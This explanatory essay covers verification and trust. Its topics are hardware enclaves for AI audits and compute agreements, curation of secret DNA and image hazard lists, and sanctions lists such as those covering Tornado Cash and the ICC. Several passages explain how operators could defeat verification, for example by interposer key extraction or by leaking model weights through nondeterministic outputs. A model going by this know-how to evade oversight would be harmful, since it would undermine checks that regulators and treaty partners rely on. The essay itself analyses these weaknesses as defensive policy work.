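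The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations, aims to help where an operator can't or won't sign anything. Its members visit machines and record which chip is where. The Ritual engineer found that this human witnessing was the only method in operation, and that it doesn't scale because someone has to check every processor. With this method, verifiers have to trust the witnesses as well as the operator's guards.

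A dishonest operator can defeat any of these methods by moving a machine out of the building after it has been certified. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach call the evidence a point-in-time snapshot, since the machine keeps passing verification until its endorsement expires or someone updates the records. The methods are still worth using for rented cloud servers and networks of nodes. They add almost nothing when the owner is the suspect, because the owner would be vouching for itself.

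### Seals, inspectors and open chips

A verifier who can't trust the owner could ask for hardware that shows or resists tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes enclosures that reveal a break-in from those that respond by disabling the chip. Enclosures that reveal a break-in are enough if inspectors can visit and misuse doesn't need to be stopped immediately. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing an AI chip, its memory and a small supervising processor in one box. If someone breaks in, the box erases its signing key and can also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Because the memory is inside the box, an attacker would have to get through the seal before fitting an interposer between it and the chip.

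Engineers still have to make this work for AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that the enclosure must let out a lot of heat without weakening the barrier, and suggests detecting tampering by filling the enclosure with radio waves and watching for changes in how they reflect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tamper-proof chips as moderately feasible within one to five years. The verifier would also have to trust whoever builds the enclosures and whoever can update the supervising processor.

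Inspection needs no new technology, and Ansari rates it as deployable now. If a cheat has altered 1 per cent of 10,000 servers, inspectors who open 300 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered server. The chance falls to 3 per cent if the cheat has altered only one server to steal its key. A cheat can remove an interposer in minutes, so visits must be unannounced or the machines sealed. The inspectors also become trusted parties, and both sides will want a say in choosing them.

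Open hardware, whose designs anyone can examine, would take the longest to develop. The Ritual engineer describes a research programme called the Trustless TEE Initiative. One part, which should take four years, aims to derive each chip's key from tiny variations in the silicon that probing tends to destroy. A complete open processor with enclaves still needs a feasibility study. Even with a published design, the factory must be trusted, since someone has to confirm that the chip it made matches the design. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that no single technique gives enough assurance of this and recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most important chips.

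### AI audits and agreements on computing power

Enclaves appeal to people who work on AI governance because purely cryptographic methods remain "egregiously expensive" for AI, as the Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* puts it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) lists earlier projects that used enclaves to certify a model's accuracy, fairness or safety scores.

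Schnabl and colleagues describe one way to run such an audit. A developer who won't reveal a model and an auditor who won't reveal the test questions both send encrypted copies to a fresh enclave. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the score to fingerprints of the model and the test, and a public log stores the statement. An enclave that later runs the model for customers can attach a signed statement to each answer, so customers know it came from the model that got that score.

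The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model, on three standard tests with 500 prompts each. It used Amazon's Nitro enclaves and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The same number of tokens cost $2.61 on a machine of the same type, half the size and without an enclave, and $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU, and the researchers expect GPUs with enclave support to reduce the overhead to about five times. With Nitro, Amazon is both the chip maker and the host, so it could break every guarantee on its own. That may be acceptable for an audit of another firm's model, but Nitro would be a poor choice for auditing Amazon.

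Enclaves would have to do more under compute agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that sign certificates about their work, for example to show that a developer trained a model with particular code and data. These certificates cover only the chips that both sides know about. To deal with hidden data centres, the paper also considers tamper-proof chips that would block forbidden jobs wherever the chips are, but it expects major technical challenges and serious trade-offs.

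In an April 2026 review, Ansari judged that attesting AI workloads in enclaves still needed research before regulators could rely on it, partly because of scale. Confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 suited jobs on a single GPU, while the largest training runs use thousands, and Nvidia had promised wider support only for a later generation. Ansari considered physical inspection, export controls and monitoring of electricity use ready, but found that the tools a treaty would need most were the least mature.

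*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) looked at AI models in use rather than in training. It rated enclave attestation as "near-term", meaning roughly two to three years away. The parts are already on sale, but none of the four large AI services in the review offered customers attested answers. The rating covers whether companies could provide the feature, not whether it would withstand an attack. It rated none of the review's 20 mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the machines itself. These ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater scored seven of the 20 mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.

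Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to avoid hardware that both sides have to trust. They would tap every cable into and out of a data centre, and a device would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. Optical splitters, which passively copy the light in a fibre, would let each side check the other's equipment without being able to interfere with it. Later, the verifier would pick hashes at random, and the owner would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility and show which declared job it came from. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one.

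Nobody has yet built the whole device, and it works only if physical monitoring rules out hidden cables and radios. Owners could also hide data in a model's answers, because repeated runs of the same model can differ slightly and the verifier has to tolerate those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 200,000 GPUs could leak up to 40 megabits a second this way, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. They cite recent progress on making models' output exactly repeatable, which would largely prevent such leaks. Despite these problems, the approach suits states that distrust each other better than enclaves do, because neither side has to trust the other's chips.

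### Imperfect enclaves as one layer

Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. As in nuclear inspections, it is enough if cheating costs companies more than complying, and if a state that cheats leaves evidence for inspectors to find. Ansari adds that even a state can't take apart thousands of chips one by one. This holds for laboratory work on the silicon, but using an interposer is much quicker. The Ritual engineer estimates that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes. At that rate, one technician could extract keys from 1,000 servers in 250 hours, or about six working weeks. If the verifier keeps no register of chips, the technician would need to extract only one key.

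One argument against using enclaves, even as an extra layer, is that a signed report from a chip looks conclusive, so a government short of money may decide that it no longer needs inspectors. Another is that the hardware may stay in use for years after someone finds a flaw that no update can fix. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sensibly makes guards and inspections a prerequisite and never relies on seals or signing keys as the only defence.

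Whether secure hardware is worth adding depends mainly on what happens when it fails. For example, each court can keep its share of a decryption key in an enclave that signs a record of every use. This adds little risk, because a court that breaks open its own enclave gets only the share it would otherwise have held. The record becomes unreliable, but the key is no easier to steal unless a flaw lets an outsider read several enclaves over the network. But if an enclave holds a secret that nobody would otherwise have collected in one place, its failure creates a new way for that secret to leak.

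The solvent company's check is small enough for a zero-knowledge proof, so the regulator has no reason to accept an enclave on the company's server. If a check is too large for a proof, running it elsewhere is usually better than trying to harden the machine of the party being checked. The company or AI developer could send its encrypted data to an enclave in a building run by an independent firm or guarded by both sides.

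In the table, every use of an enclave also requires trust in the chip maker.

| Situation | Who can open the machine | Whether to rely on an enclave | What to add | Further trusted parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The check is small enough to prove | Anyone | No | A zero-knowledge proof | Those who set up and write the proof system |
| A cloud firm hosts a stranger's data | A firm with little to gain | Yes, unless the firm or its government wants the data | Proof of location, current patches, separate keys | The cloud firm |
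| Anonymous nodes repeat a public calculation | Each operator | Yes, as a supplement | Several operators, with an alarm if answers differ | At least one honest operator |
| Anonymous nodes share a master key | Each operator | No | Approved operators and a split key | Whoever approves operators |
| Key holders log their decryptions | Each holder, for their own share | Yes, for the log | Different makers and a threshold | Enough honest holders |
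| An auditor tests a developer's AI model | An independent host | Yes | Published audit code and a public log of results | The host and the auditor |
| A regulator checks a company's own servers | The suspect | Only as a supplement | Surprise inspections, seals, a register of chips | Inspectors and makers of seals |
| States verify each other's data centres | The suspect, with a state's resources | No; at most one layer among several | Network taps, inspections, a jointly guarded facility | Inspectors and guards from both sides |

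## Supervising a secret list of hazards

A curator still decides what is on the list, whichever tool checks the orders. Anyone can read and judge a public list, but when a list is kept secret because publishing it would help wrongdoers, the people whose orders are screened can't see what counts as a match.

The curator of a secret hazard list can abuse it by adding entries that serve another purpose, such as a rival firm's product or a political cartoon, or by leaving out real hazards. In either case, the cryptography still works and hides what the curator did. Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha of Princeton University built a system for finding child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in encrypted messages. In an article excerpted in Slashdot's *We Built a CSAM System Like Apple's*, they warned that a service could swap in any other list and leave its users "none the wiser".

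### Who decides which DNA is dangerous

Private organisations wrote the first screening rules for DNA. In 2002 researchers made poliovirus from chemicals. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that private organisations took the first steps against misuse and had developed screening software by the mid-2000s. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, has a common screening protocol. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that its members voluntarily monitor 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis.

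Governments contributed lists of controlled organisms and much advice. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* explains the US health department's guidance, which recommends that providers verify that anyone who receives a "sequence of concern" is legitimate and that everyone involved keep records. IBBIS, a Geneva non-profit launched in 2024, publishes free screening software whose code anyone can read.

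SecureDNA's curation staff compile the list from many official and scientific sources. According to Baum and colleagues, it covers toxins and pathogens under American, Chinese and European export controls, and those listed by the Australia Group, an association of exporting countries. It also covers every virus known to make people ill, whether or not any law controls it. Region tags on the entries let the system's answers follow local rules.

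The staff still have a lot of discretion, because official lists name organisms while the system compares short pieces of DNA. They have to decide which parts of an organism are dangerous, which variants to add, and which pieces to drop because harmless organisms share them. In the designers' test on real orders, nearly two-fifths of the genes that the system would have refused came from close relatives of a regulated or potentially pandemic virus. Refusing them seems sensible, since almost all these relatives cause disease in people or animals, but it was SecureDNA's choice. The designers published all the system's code except the part that generates the database, so outsiders can't study how SecureDNA makes its list.

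### What SecureDNA hides, and from whom

When Baum and colleagues wrote their paper, every hazard in SecureDNA's database was already public. If an order matched one, the provider could see which part of it matched and tell the customer. The designers wanted secrecy for threats that few people know about yet. A scientist who identifies one can add it to the database without revealing what it is to the keyservers, the database operator or, optionally, the other contributing scientists.

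That last option is hard to defend, because it allows entries that no second person has reviewed. A dishonest contributor could add part of a competitor's gene therapy. The contributor could then find out which providers receive orders for it, with help from the database operator, who sees which entries match. The competitor would probably complain if its order were refused, since it knows its own product is harmless, but nobody would complain if a hazard were left off the list.

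SecureDNA also hides which variants of a hazard it has listed. Viruses can mutate in more ways than a database could hold, so the staff include only a selection of variants. From time to time they make a new selection and rebuild the database, which they call re-spinning, so that whatever an attacker has learned about the variants goes out of date.

When Sherman and colleagues showed the developers how to get around the limit on queries, the developers replied that keeping the list secret was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. Sherman and colleagues disagree and point out that a system without this goal could be much simpler. The developers' reply weakens the case for hiding everything. A curator could publish the names of all well-known hazards and keep secret only the choice of variants and the few new threats. Outsiders would then have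 to take much less on trust.

Some people in the field want some secrecy about the companies too. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 aims of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. One aim is "strategic ambiguity", which means leaving bad actors unsure which companies might let an order through. This also makes it hard for honest outsiders to compare companies, so someone has to test them in confidence. Sentinel also aims for 90 per cent of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests.

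Whoever grants exemptions in effect edits the list for one customer. A laboratory developing a poultry vaccine could get its SecureDNA biosafety officer's approval to order DNA from strains of avian influenza, and its members could then have that DNA sent to the laboratory's registered address. The officer will often work for the institution that wants the DNA. Baum and colleagues also mention commercial vetting services open to researchers anywhere, where the customer may be paying the person who decides. National biosafety authorities would do well to pick some exemptions at random each year and ask the officers to justify them.

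### The US policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced a 2024 DNA screening framework that had relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves. The Nuclear Threat Initiative commentary *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says that anyone with federal funding for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use a screening system that NIST has verified, check who their customers are and keep records for at least eight years. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that the health and agriculture departments will jointly publish a list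 of qualifying suppliers.

The policy also makes NIST a curator, responsible for maintaining the official list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. NIST will also test screening systems and suppliers by posing as an attacker. A public agency is easier to hold accountable than a foundation's staff, but NIST's duties depend on available funding, and a later administration can rewrite the policy.

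Verified screening systems will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so the list will determine which orders those authorities hear about as well as which ones suppliers stop. A government could monitor a particular field of research by adding a few entries. There is no sign that anyone intends this, but the possibility is a good reason for people outside the government to review additions.

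The policy doesn't cover buyers without federal funding. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require screening by every company that sells to US customers. Major American DNA companies support a law for the whole market. They may be right, but they would also benefit from it, because competitors that skip the checks would have to start paying for them.

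*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture as a risk and compares the American effort with initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins suggests that US market-access rules could spread screening worldwide without a treaty, because foreign companies want American customers. If so, an American agency might decide what laboratories in other countries can order, and their governments would have no vote on the list.

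### Apple's plan for private photos

If a secret list of hazardous DNA sequences omits an entry, someone could start a pandemic, while a false entry usually delays an experiment. False entries are a more serious concern on a secret list of illegal images, because they could let a government search private photos for signs of dissent.

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos people upload to its iCloud storage. It was to work like this:

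1. Child-safety groups supply fingerprints of known images. The fingerprints are of a kind that usually stays the same when someone resizes or slightly edits a picture. Apple keeps only those that groups under at least two separate governments have supplied.
2. Apple scrambles the list with a secret key and puts the same copy on every phone. The phone fingerprints each photo before uploading it, but can't tell whether the photo matches.
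3. The phone attaches an encrypted voucher to each photo. Each match gives Apple one share of a key, as in a threshold scheme, and 30 shares let it open the vouchers of the matching photos.
4. Apple compares those photos with the list again, using a second kind of fingerprint. A member of staff then looks at reduced copies and decides whether to report the account to NCMEC, the US centre that collects such reports.

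The threshold was there to prevent accidents. Apple assumed that one innocent photo in a million would match by mistake. If mistakes are independent, the chance that an innocent account with N photos reaches 30 matches is about

P = Σ e^(−λ) · λᵏ / k!, summed over k from 30 upwards, with λ = N / 1,000,000.

An account would need nearly six million photos before P reached one in a trillion. The independence assumption is doubtful because people take many near-identical photos of the same scene, and these would tend to match together. People could also doctor innocent pictures to produce matches. The blog Educated Guesswork describes the second fingerprint as a way to keep false matches from reaching the human reviewers.

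The threshold does not stop a dishonest curator, who can add 30 entries as easily as one. Apple intended human review and the rule about two governments to address this. If Apple was honest, a government that controlled one child-safety group would have needed help from a group under another government to add a picture of a protest banner. The attack would then have worked only if Apple's reviewers reported a photo of a banner as child abuse.

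However, requiring groups to agree makes it easier to keep real entries off the list. If an item goes on the list only when at least k of n groups supply it, then k groups can add a false entry, and n − k + 1 can keep a real one out.

| Groups that must supply an item | Groups needed to add a false entry | Groups needed to keep out a real one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
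| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

A list for searching private photos should have a high k, even though it will miss images that only a few groups have found. A list of DNA hazards should have a low k and a quick way to remove mistakes. Like key holders, the groups count separately only if they are independent, and allied governments might well ask their groups to add the same items.

Critics did not think these precautions were enough. Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple's Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021) objects that neither a user's phone nor the public could verify anything about the images Apple was looking for, and that NCMEC's internal process was not public. It concedes that existing scanning systems have the same defects, though they don't claim to protect users' privacy. Apple said outsiders could verify parts of its system, but Educated Guesswork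 points out that this depended on people reverse-engineering Apple's software to learn how the fingerprints worked.

The most serious objection came from civil-society groups, which feared that such systems would soon expand to other kinds of material, especially under pressure from foreign governments (Scheffler and Mayer 2023). Apple promised to refuse any government demand to expand its system. That promise was probably sincere, but a company can't promise to disobey every future law in every country where it sells phones. Once the system was running, a government would only have had to ask for a different list.

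Apple postponed the plan within a month and later dropped it. The blog post *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection* includes notes on both decisions, which Apple made while the post was being written. In August 2023 Apple explained its reasons, which included the critics' argument that scanning for one kind of content could lead to mass surveillance.

### What outsiders can verify about a secret list

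*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents protocols for three public checks in response to these criticisms. Outside groups can certify that they approve the list, the service can prove that a particular lawful picture is not on it, and users eventually find out if their files produced a false match. The researchers describe the protocols as practical, efficient and compatible with existing designs, but accept that technology alone can't settle whether to trust the list or the software.

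These checks mean little unless the curator first commits to each version of the list. A common way to do this is with a Merkle tree. The curator hashes each entry together with some random data, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one short value remains. This value, called the root, serves as a commitment to the whole list. To prove that an entry is on a list of a million, the curator shows the 20 hashes that connect it to the root, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. With 32-byte hashes, that comes to 640 bytes.

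If the curator publishes the root, users can check that they all have the same version of the list, which rules out a separate one for a particular person or country. Apple intended to publish a root for this reason. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) proposes storing successive roots with independent witnesses or on a public blockchain, where auditors can collect them.

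Groups that have inspected the list can then sign the root, and users' software can reject any version without enough signatures. Signing each entry separately also shows which groups approved which entries. In the blocklisting design, a user's device receives the curators' signatures along with a match, and treats the material as harmless if any required signature fails. Separate signatures take more storage, since three common 64-byte signatures for each of a million entries would take up 192 megabytes.

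Re-spinning complicates approval because reviewers would have to inspect SecureDNA's list again after every change. They could instead approve the underlying hazards and the program that generates the variants. In principle, the curator could then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that each new version was generated by that program from those hazards, without revealing the variants.

Proving that something is absent is harder. One simple method uses keyed fingerprints like SecureDNA's. In the earlier example, modulo 23 with the key 5, suppose the list has three items with public fingerprints 3, 9 and 12. Raising these to the power 5 gives 13, 8 and 18, so the curator commits to the sorted list 8, 13, 18. A newspaper wants proof that its cartoon, whose public fingerprint is 2, is not on the list.

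1. The curator calculates 2⁵ = 32, which is 9 modulo 23, and proves in zero knowledge that it used the same key as for the list.
2. The curator reveals the entries 8 and 13, with the hashes that show they are next to each other in the committed list.
3. The newspaper sees that 9 would have to come between them, so the cartoon is not on the list.

In a group of realistic size, the newspaper can't tell which items 8 and 13 stand for. The proof also depends on the whole list being in order, since a curator could otherwise hide the 9 elsewhere. The groups that approve the list therefore have to check the order before they sign. *Proofs of Zero Knowledge* describes another extension of Merkle trees that lets a database prove it has no entry for a request. This extension is faster than the more general "zero-knowledge sets" of Micali and colleagues, and it lets several people add entries.

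Proofs of absence suit images better than DNA. A civil-liberties group could pick a thousand famous protest pictures and demand a proof for each one. Each proof would cover only the exact fingerprint, and a heavily edited copy of the picture might have a different fingerprint. Offering proofs for any DNA sequence would let an attacker find the gaps in the list, so the curator of a DNA list should give them only for a fixed set of harmless sequences that independent biologists have chosen.

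Notifying users can reveal misuse that none of the other checks would find, because users know what their files were. If forty people received notices and all had photographed the same demonstration, a journalist would soon spot the pattern. Delaying the notices gives investigators time to act before a real suspect finds out. But notifying users of false matches helps only if the service admits the matches were false, and a captured reviewer could classify the demonstration photos as correct matches.

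The blocklisting design lets users dispute a match themselves. They can publish the blocked item with the curators' signatures, or give both to a journalist or a court that keeps their names secret. The signatures prove that those curators listed the item, and anyone who sees the item can judge whether it is harmful.

### Whether an entry deserves its place

A signature on a fingerprint proves that a group approved the entry, but someone still has to examine the picture or virus behind it to judge whether it belongs on the list. Possessing the pictures is a crime in most countries, so an ordinary auditor can't inspect a sample. NCMEC is one of the few organisations that can legally look at them, and much of its money comes from the US government. Even with every protocol in place, the public would know only that NCMEC had approved an entry and would have to trust that it had good reasons.

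A DNA list is easier to review because biologists may lawfully read it. A confidential panel could pick entries at random and ask the curator to justify them. Its members should come from different employers and countries, and at least some should be able to recognise a competitor's product. Secret entries could lapse after two years unless the panel renews them. By then many of the hazards will be public and can move to the open part of the list.

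Finding omissions requires a different test, because the checks above only examine what is on the list or confirm that harmless items are absent. Testers can submit orders that the system should refuse, as NIST plans to do. If a list lacks 2 per cent of the hazards it should have, 150 test orders chosen at random have a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one gap. Like random inspections of servers, they would probably miss a single case, such as one entry removed as a favour. To catch such a removal, the panel would have to compare each version of the list with the previous one and ask about every deletion. The published roots would let the panel confirm that the curator had shown it the versions actually in use.

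## Relying on a sanctions list

Anyone can download the US list of sanctioned people and organisations, so outsiders don't need special protocols to find out what is on it. But the US government decides whom to list as a matter of foreign policy, and other governments may consider an entry wrong or unlawful. Private companies also add to the list before anyone uses it to screen a payment, and their additions are often not public.

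### From a government's list to an approved deposit

Suppose a buyer pays the solvent company in cryptocurrency and wants to show that the money is clean without revealing past dealings. The buyer can put the money into a shared pool and withdraw it to a new address, using a zero-knowledge proof that the withdrawal comes from one of a set of approved deposits, without revealing which. The company must still trust that whoever drew up the set chose well.

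The set starts from an official list, such as the one the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps. The list names people, organisations and some blockchain addresses. The Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) explains that OFAC's sanctions also cover any entity in which sanctioned persons own a stake of 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly. If two listed people hold 30 and 25 per cent of a company, Americans may not deal with it, even if the company itself is not on the list.

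Analytics firms such as Chainalysis, Elliptic and TRM Labs work out which other addresses belong to listed people or to thieves. If one transaction spends from two Bitcoin addresses, for example, the firms usually infer that both have the same owner. The inference is often right, but some privacy software deliberately combines payments from strangers. In September 2026 a US appeals court upheld the conviction of the man who ran Bitcoin Fog, a service for disguising the origin of bitcoins. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the judges found the forensic evidence linking him to the service sufficiently reliable. That evidence concerned one defendant, whose lawyers could question the experts. People whose addresses a firm flags by mistake get no such hearing and may never learn which firm flagged them.

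A set provider then decides which deposits to approve. On Privacy Pools, which runs on Ethereum, the provider is the company 0xbow. L2BEAT's *Privacy Pools* reports that 0xbow screens depositors under its own rules, usually within hours, and can refuse any deposit or remove an approved one later. Every withdrawal proof must use the latest set, as Privacy Pools' *ASP Layer* also states. Excluded depositors can always take their money back, but 0xbow can stop them from doing so privately.

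The system's setup ceremony had 80 contributions in its first phase and 514 in its second, but 0xbow can exclude a depositor on its own. In March 2026 it removed all deposits of one digital currency from the set for 13 days, and for two hours it published a set with no real deposits, which stopped all private withdrawals. L2BEAT also warns that 0xbow could publish a set with only one deposit, so a proof based on that set would identify the depositor.

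Finally, the exchange, bank or solvent company that receives the money decides whose sets to accept.

| Who can exclude someone | On what evidence | What appeal there is |
|---|---|---|
| A government | An official file, parts of which may be secret | Usually a petition to the office that made the listing, then a court |
| An analytics firm | Patterns in transactions, and information from customers and police | A complaint, if the person finds out which firm to write to |
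| A set provider | The firm's data and the provider's own checks | Whatever the provider chooses to offer |
| The recipient of the money | The provider's reputation | Usually none, other than finding another recipient |

Errors can spread quickly along this chain. Days after OFAC listed the service Tornado Cash in August 2022, someone used it to send unsolicited payments of 0.1 ether to many well-known people. The website of the lending service Aave then blocked some of them because TRM Labs had flagged their addresses.

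Under some designs, a mistake would affect more people. In *A Private Smart Wallet with Probabilistic Compliance* (2025), money inherits the status of the payments it came from, and an authority can flag a payment afterwards. If each recipient pays three others, a flag on one person's money reaches 81 people by the fourth round of payments. This rule makes it harder to launder stolen money by passing it on, but most of those people could not have known anything was wrong.

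### Why most excluded deposits can be honest

Suppose a pool holds 10,000 deposits, of which 100 are illicit. The provider's filter catches 95 of the illicit deposits and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest ones, or 198. About two-thirds of the deposits it excludes are therefore honest.

The provider can still truthfully advertise that 99.95 per cent of the deposits it approves are clean, since only 5 of the remaining 9,707 are illicit. An exchange that relies on the provider cares about that figure and has little reason to ask about the 198.

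If p is the share of deposits that are illicit, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of honest deposits it wrongly flags, the honest share of the excluded deposits is

f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + cp).

The share of exclusions that are mistakes depends heavily on p, the share of deposits that are illicit. *Van Loon v. TREA* (Willett, 2024), a US appeal judgment on Tornado Cash, cites evidence that nearly a quarter of the money sent to such services in 2022 was tied to laundering. If a quarter of the deposits in the example were illicit, the same filter would exclude 2,375 illicit deposits and 150 honest ones, so only 6 per cent of the exclusions would be mistakes. As a pool attracts more honest users, a larger share of the deposits it excludes will be honest, even if the filter's error rates stay the same.

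Appeals correct only some of these errors. Suppose again that 1 per cent of deposits are illicit, and that half of the wrongly excluded depositors and all of the illicit ones appeal. A reviewer who decides 90 per cent of cases correctly would restore 89 honest deposits and about 10 illicit ones. Of the roughly 195 deposits still excluded, 109 would be honest, which is more than half. Many honest people won't appeal because they would have to give up the privacy they came for.

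These rates are invented. Real ones are hard to measure because a provider rarely finds out whether a deposit it excluded was honest.

### Tornado Cash, 2022 to 2025

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that pools people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't match withdrawals to deposits. When OFAC listed it on 8 August 2022, the U.S. Department of the Treasury said it had been used to launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million that North Korea's Lazarus Group hackers had stolen from the Ronin bridge. The $7 billion seems to have been everything that had ever passed through the mixer. Elliptic estimated that about $1.5 billion was the proceeds of crime.

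OFAC had listed a website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts. Nobody, including their developers, could change or remove at least 20 of those contracts. Six users of the mixer sued. One had used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort without drawing the attention of Russian hackers.

A trial court in Texas ruled for the government in August 2023, but the appeals court reversed it on 26 November 2024. Willett, writing for the court, held that the law lets the government block the property of foreign persons, and that software nobody can own or control is not property. He called the government's worries about laundering "undeniably legitimate". The users won because Congress had not given OFAC this power, not because the evidence was weak or the harm to honest people was too great. A scheme's designers therefore can't assume that the courts will correct an entry just because it is unfair.

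The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025. WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025) quotes it as saying it had "exercised our discretion". DL News reports that the Treasury then told the trial judge the case was moot, and the users objected. Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following The Fifth Circuit's Decision* (2025) describes their concern that an office that removes an entry at its own discretion could put it back. In April the judge ruled the listing unlawful and barred the government from enforcing it, according to MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025). Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* notes that one of the mixer's founders stayed on the list, as did other mixers.

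Honest users waited more than 31 months for OFAC to remove Tornado Cash from its sanctions list, and private curators can take even longer to lift their own restrictions. L2BEAT reports that 0xbow may ask for an extra proof about money that came out of Tornado Cash. That may be a sensible precaution, given how many thieves used the mixer. But it is now 0xbow's own policy, and a court ruling on OFAC's powers will not change it.

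### The International Criminal Court

The dispute over the International Criminal Court (ICC) is about whether the people on the list did anything wrong. The court tries people for war crimes and other atrocities. EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026) explains that the United States, which never joined, denies that the court can try Americans without US consent. The court's statute gives it jurisdiction over crimes committed in any member state, whatever the suspect's nationality.

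President Trump authorised sanctions in February 2025, and the US soon added the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) to its sanctions list. By September 2026 it had listed 13 officials (YAC News, *US prepares to sanction the ICC*, 2026). One was the court's president, Tomoko Akane, whose listing the court called a "flagrant attack" on its independence (AFP, *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence*, 2026). On 9 October the US listed the court itself. Quell reports in *‘Piece by piece’* (2026) that this cuts the court off from American financial services, technology companies and dollars, and that Americans have six months to end their dealings with it.

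Companies carry out most of the exclusion, sometimes far from the United States. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, says American firms closed his accounts and Expedia cancelled his hotel booking in France. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) warns that European banks, insurers and technology firms could face US penalties if they keep serving the court. It adds that the sanctions may deter campaign groups from giving the court evidence. The Dutch foreign minister called it "challenging" to keep the court's payments flowing, according to The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026). Amnesty International USA's *EU* (2026) calls for the court to have access to the European Central Bank.

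Eight US allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, jointly objected to the sanctions. The European Union could go further and activate its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with the foreign sanctions listed in it. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urges the European Commission to do this before the six months run out. EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026) reports that the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, considers it a last resort, and on 9 November the Commission had no date for a decision.

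If the EU did activate it, a set provider in Paris might break European law by removing the court's deposits, while a provider in New York would break American law by approving them, so no single set could satisfy both laws. Because money considered clean in one country may be forbidden in another, a proof should name the list it relies on and the version. The company that receives the proof can then decide whether it has to obey that list.

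Three of the judges are suing to overturn their listings and the order behind them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. If their suit takes as long as the Tornado Cash case, any provider that follows the US list will exclude them for years, even if they win.

### Kadi and the UN Ombudsperson

Courts and diplomats spent more than a decade working out what a fair review of a sanctions listing requires, largely because of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee put him on its list of people linked to Al-Qaida, and the EU froze his assets without showing him the evidence. In September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him because he had no chance to answer the case against him.

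The Commission sent Kadi a summary of the reasons and kept his assets frozen. The court ruled for him again in July 2013. It held that the authorities must support at least one of their reasons with solid enough evidence, and that judges may examine secret material. Court review is a much stronger safeguard than a right to write to the office that made the listing, but it was slow. The UN had already removed Kadi from its list in October 2012.

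That removal followed a review by the UN's Ombudsperson, an independent official whose post the Security Council created in 2009 after pressure from courts and governments. The Ombudsperson normally spends four months gathering information and two in dialogue with the listed person, can extend both periods, and then makes a recommendation to the committee. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone takes effect after 60 days unless all 15 members of the committee vote against it or one of them refers the case to the full Security Council. Before that, a single member could keep a person on the list indefinitely by refusing to agree to the removal.

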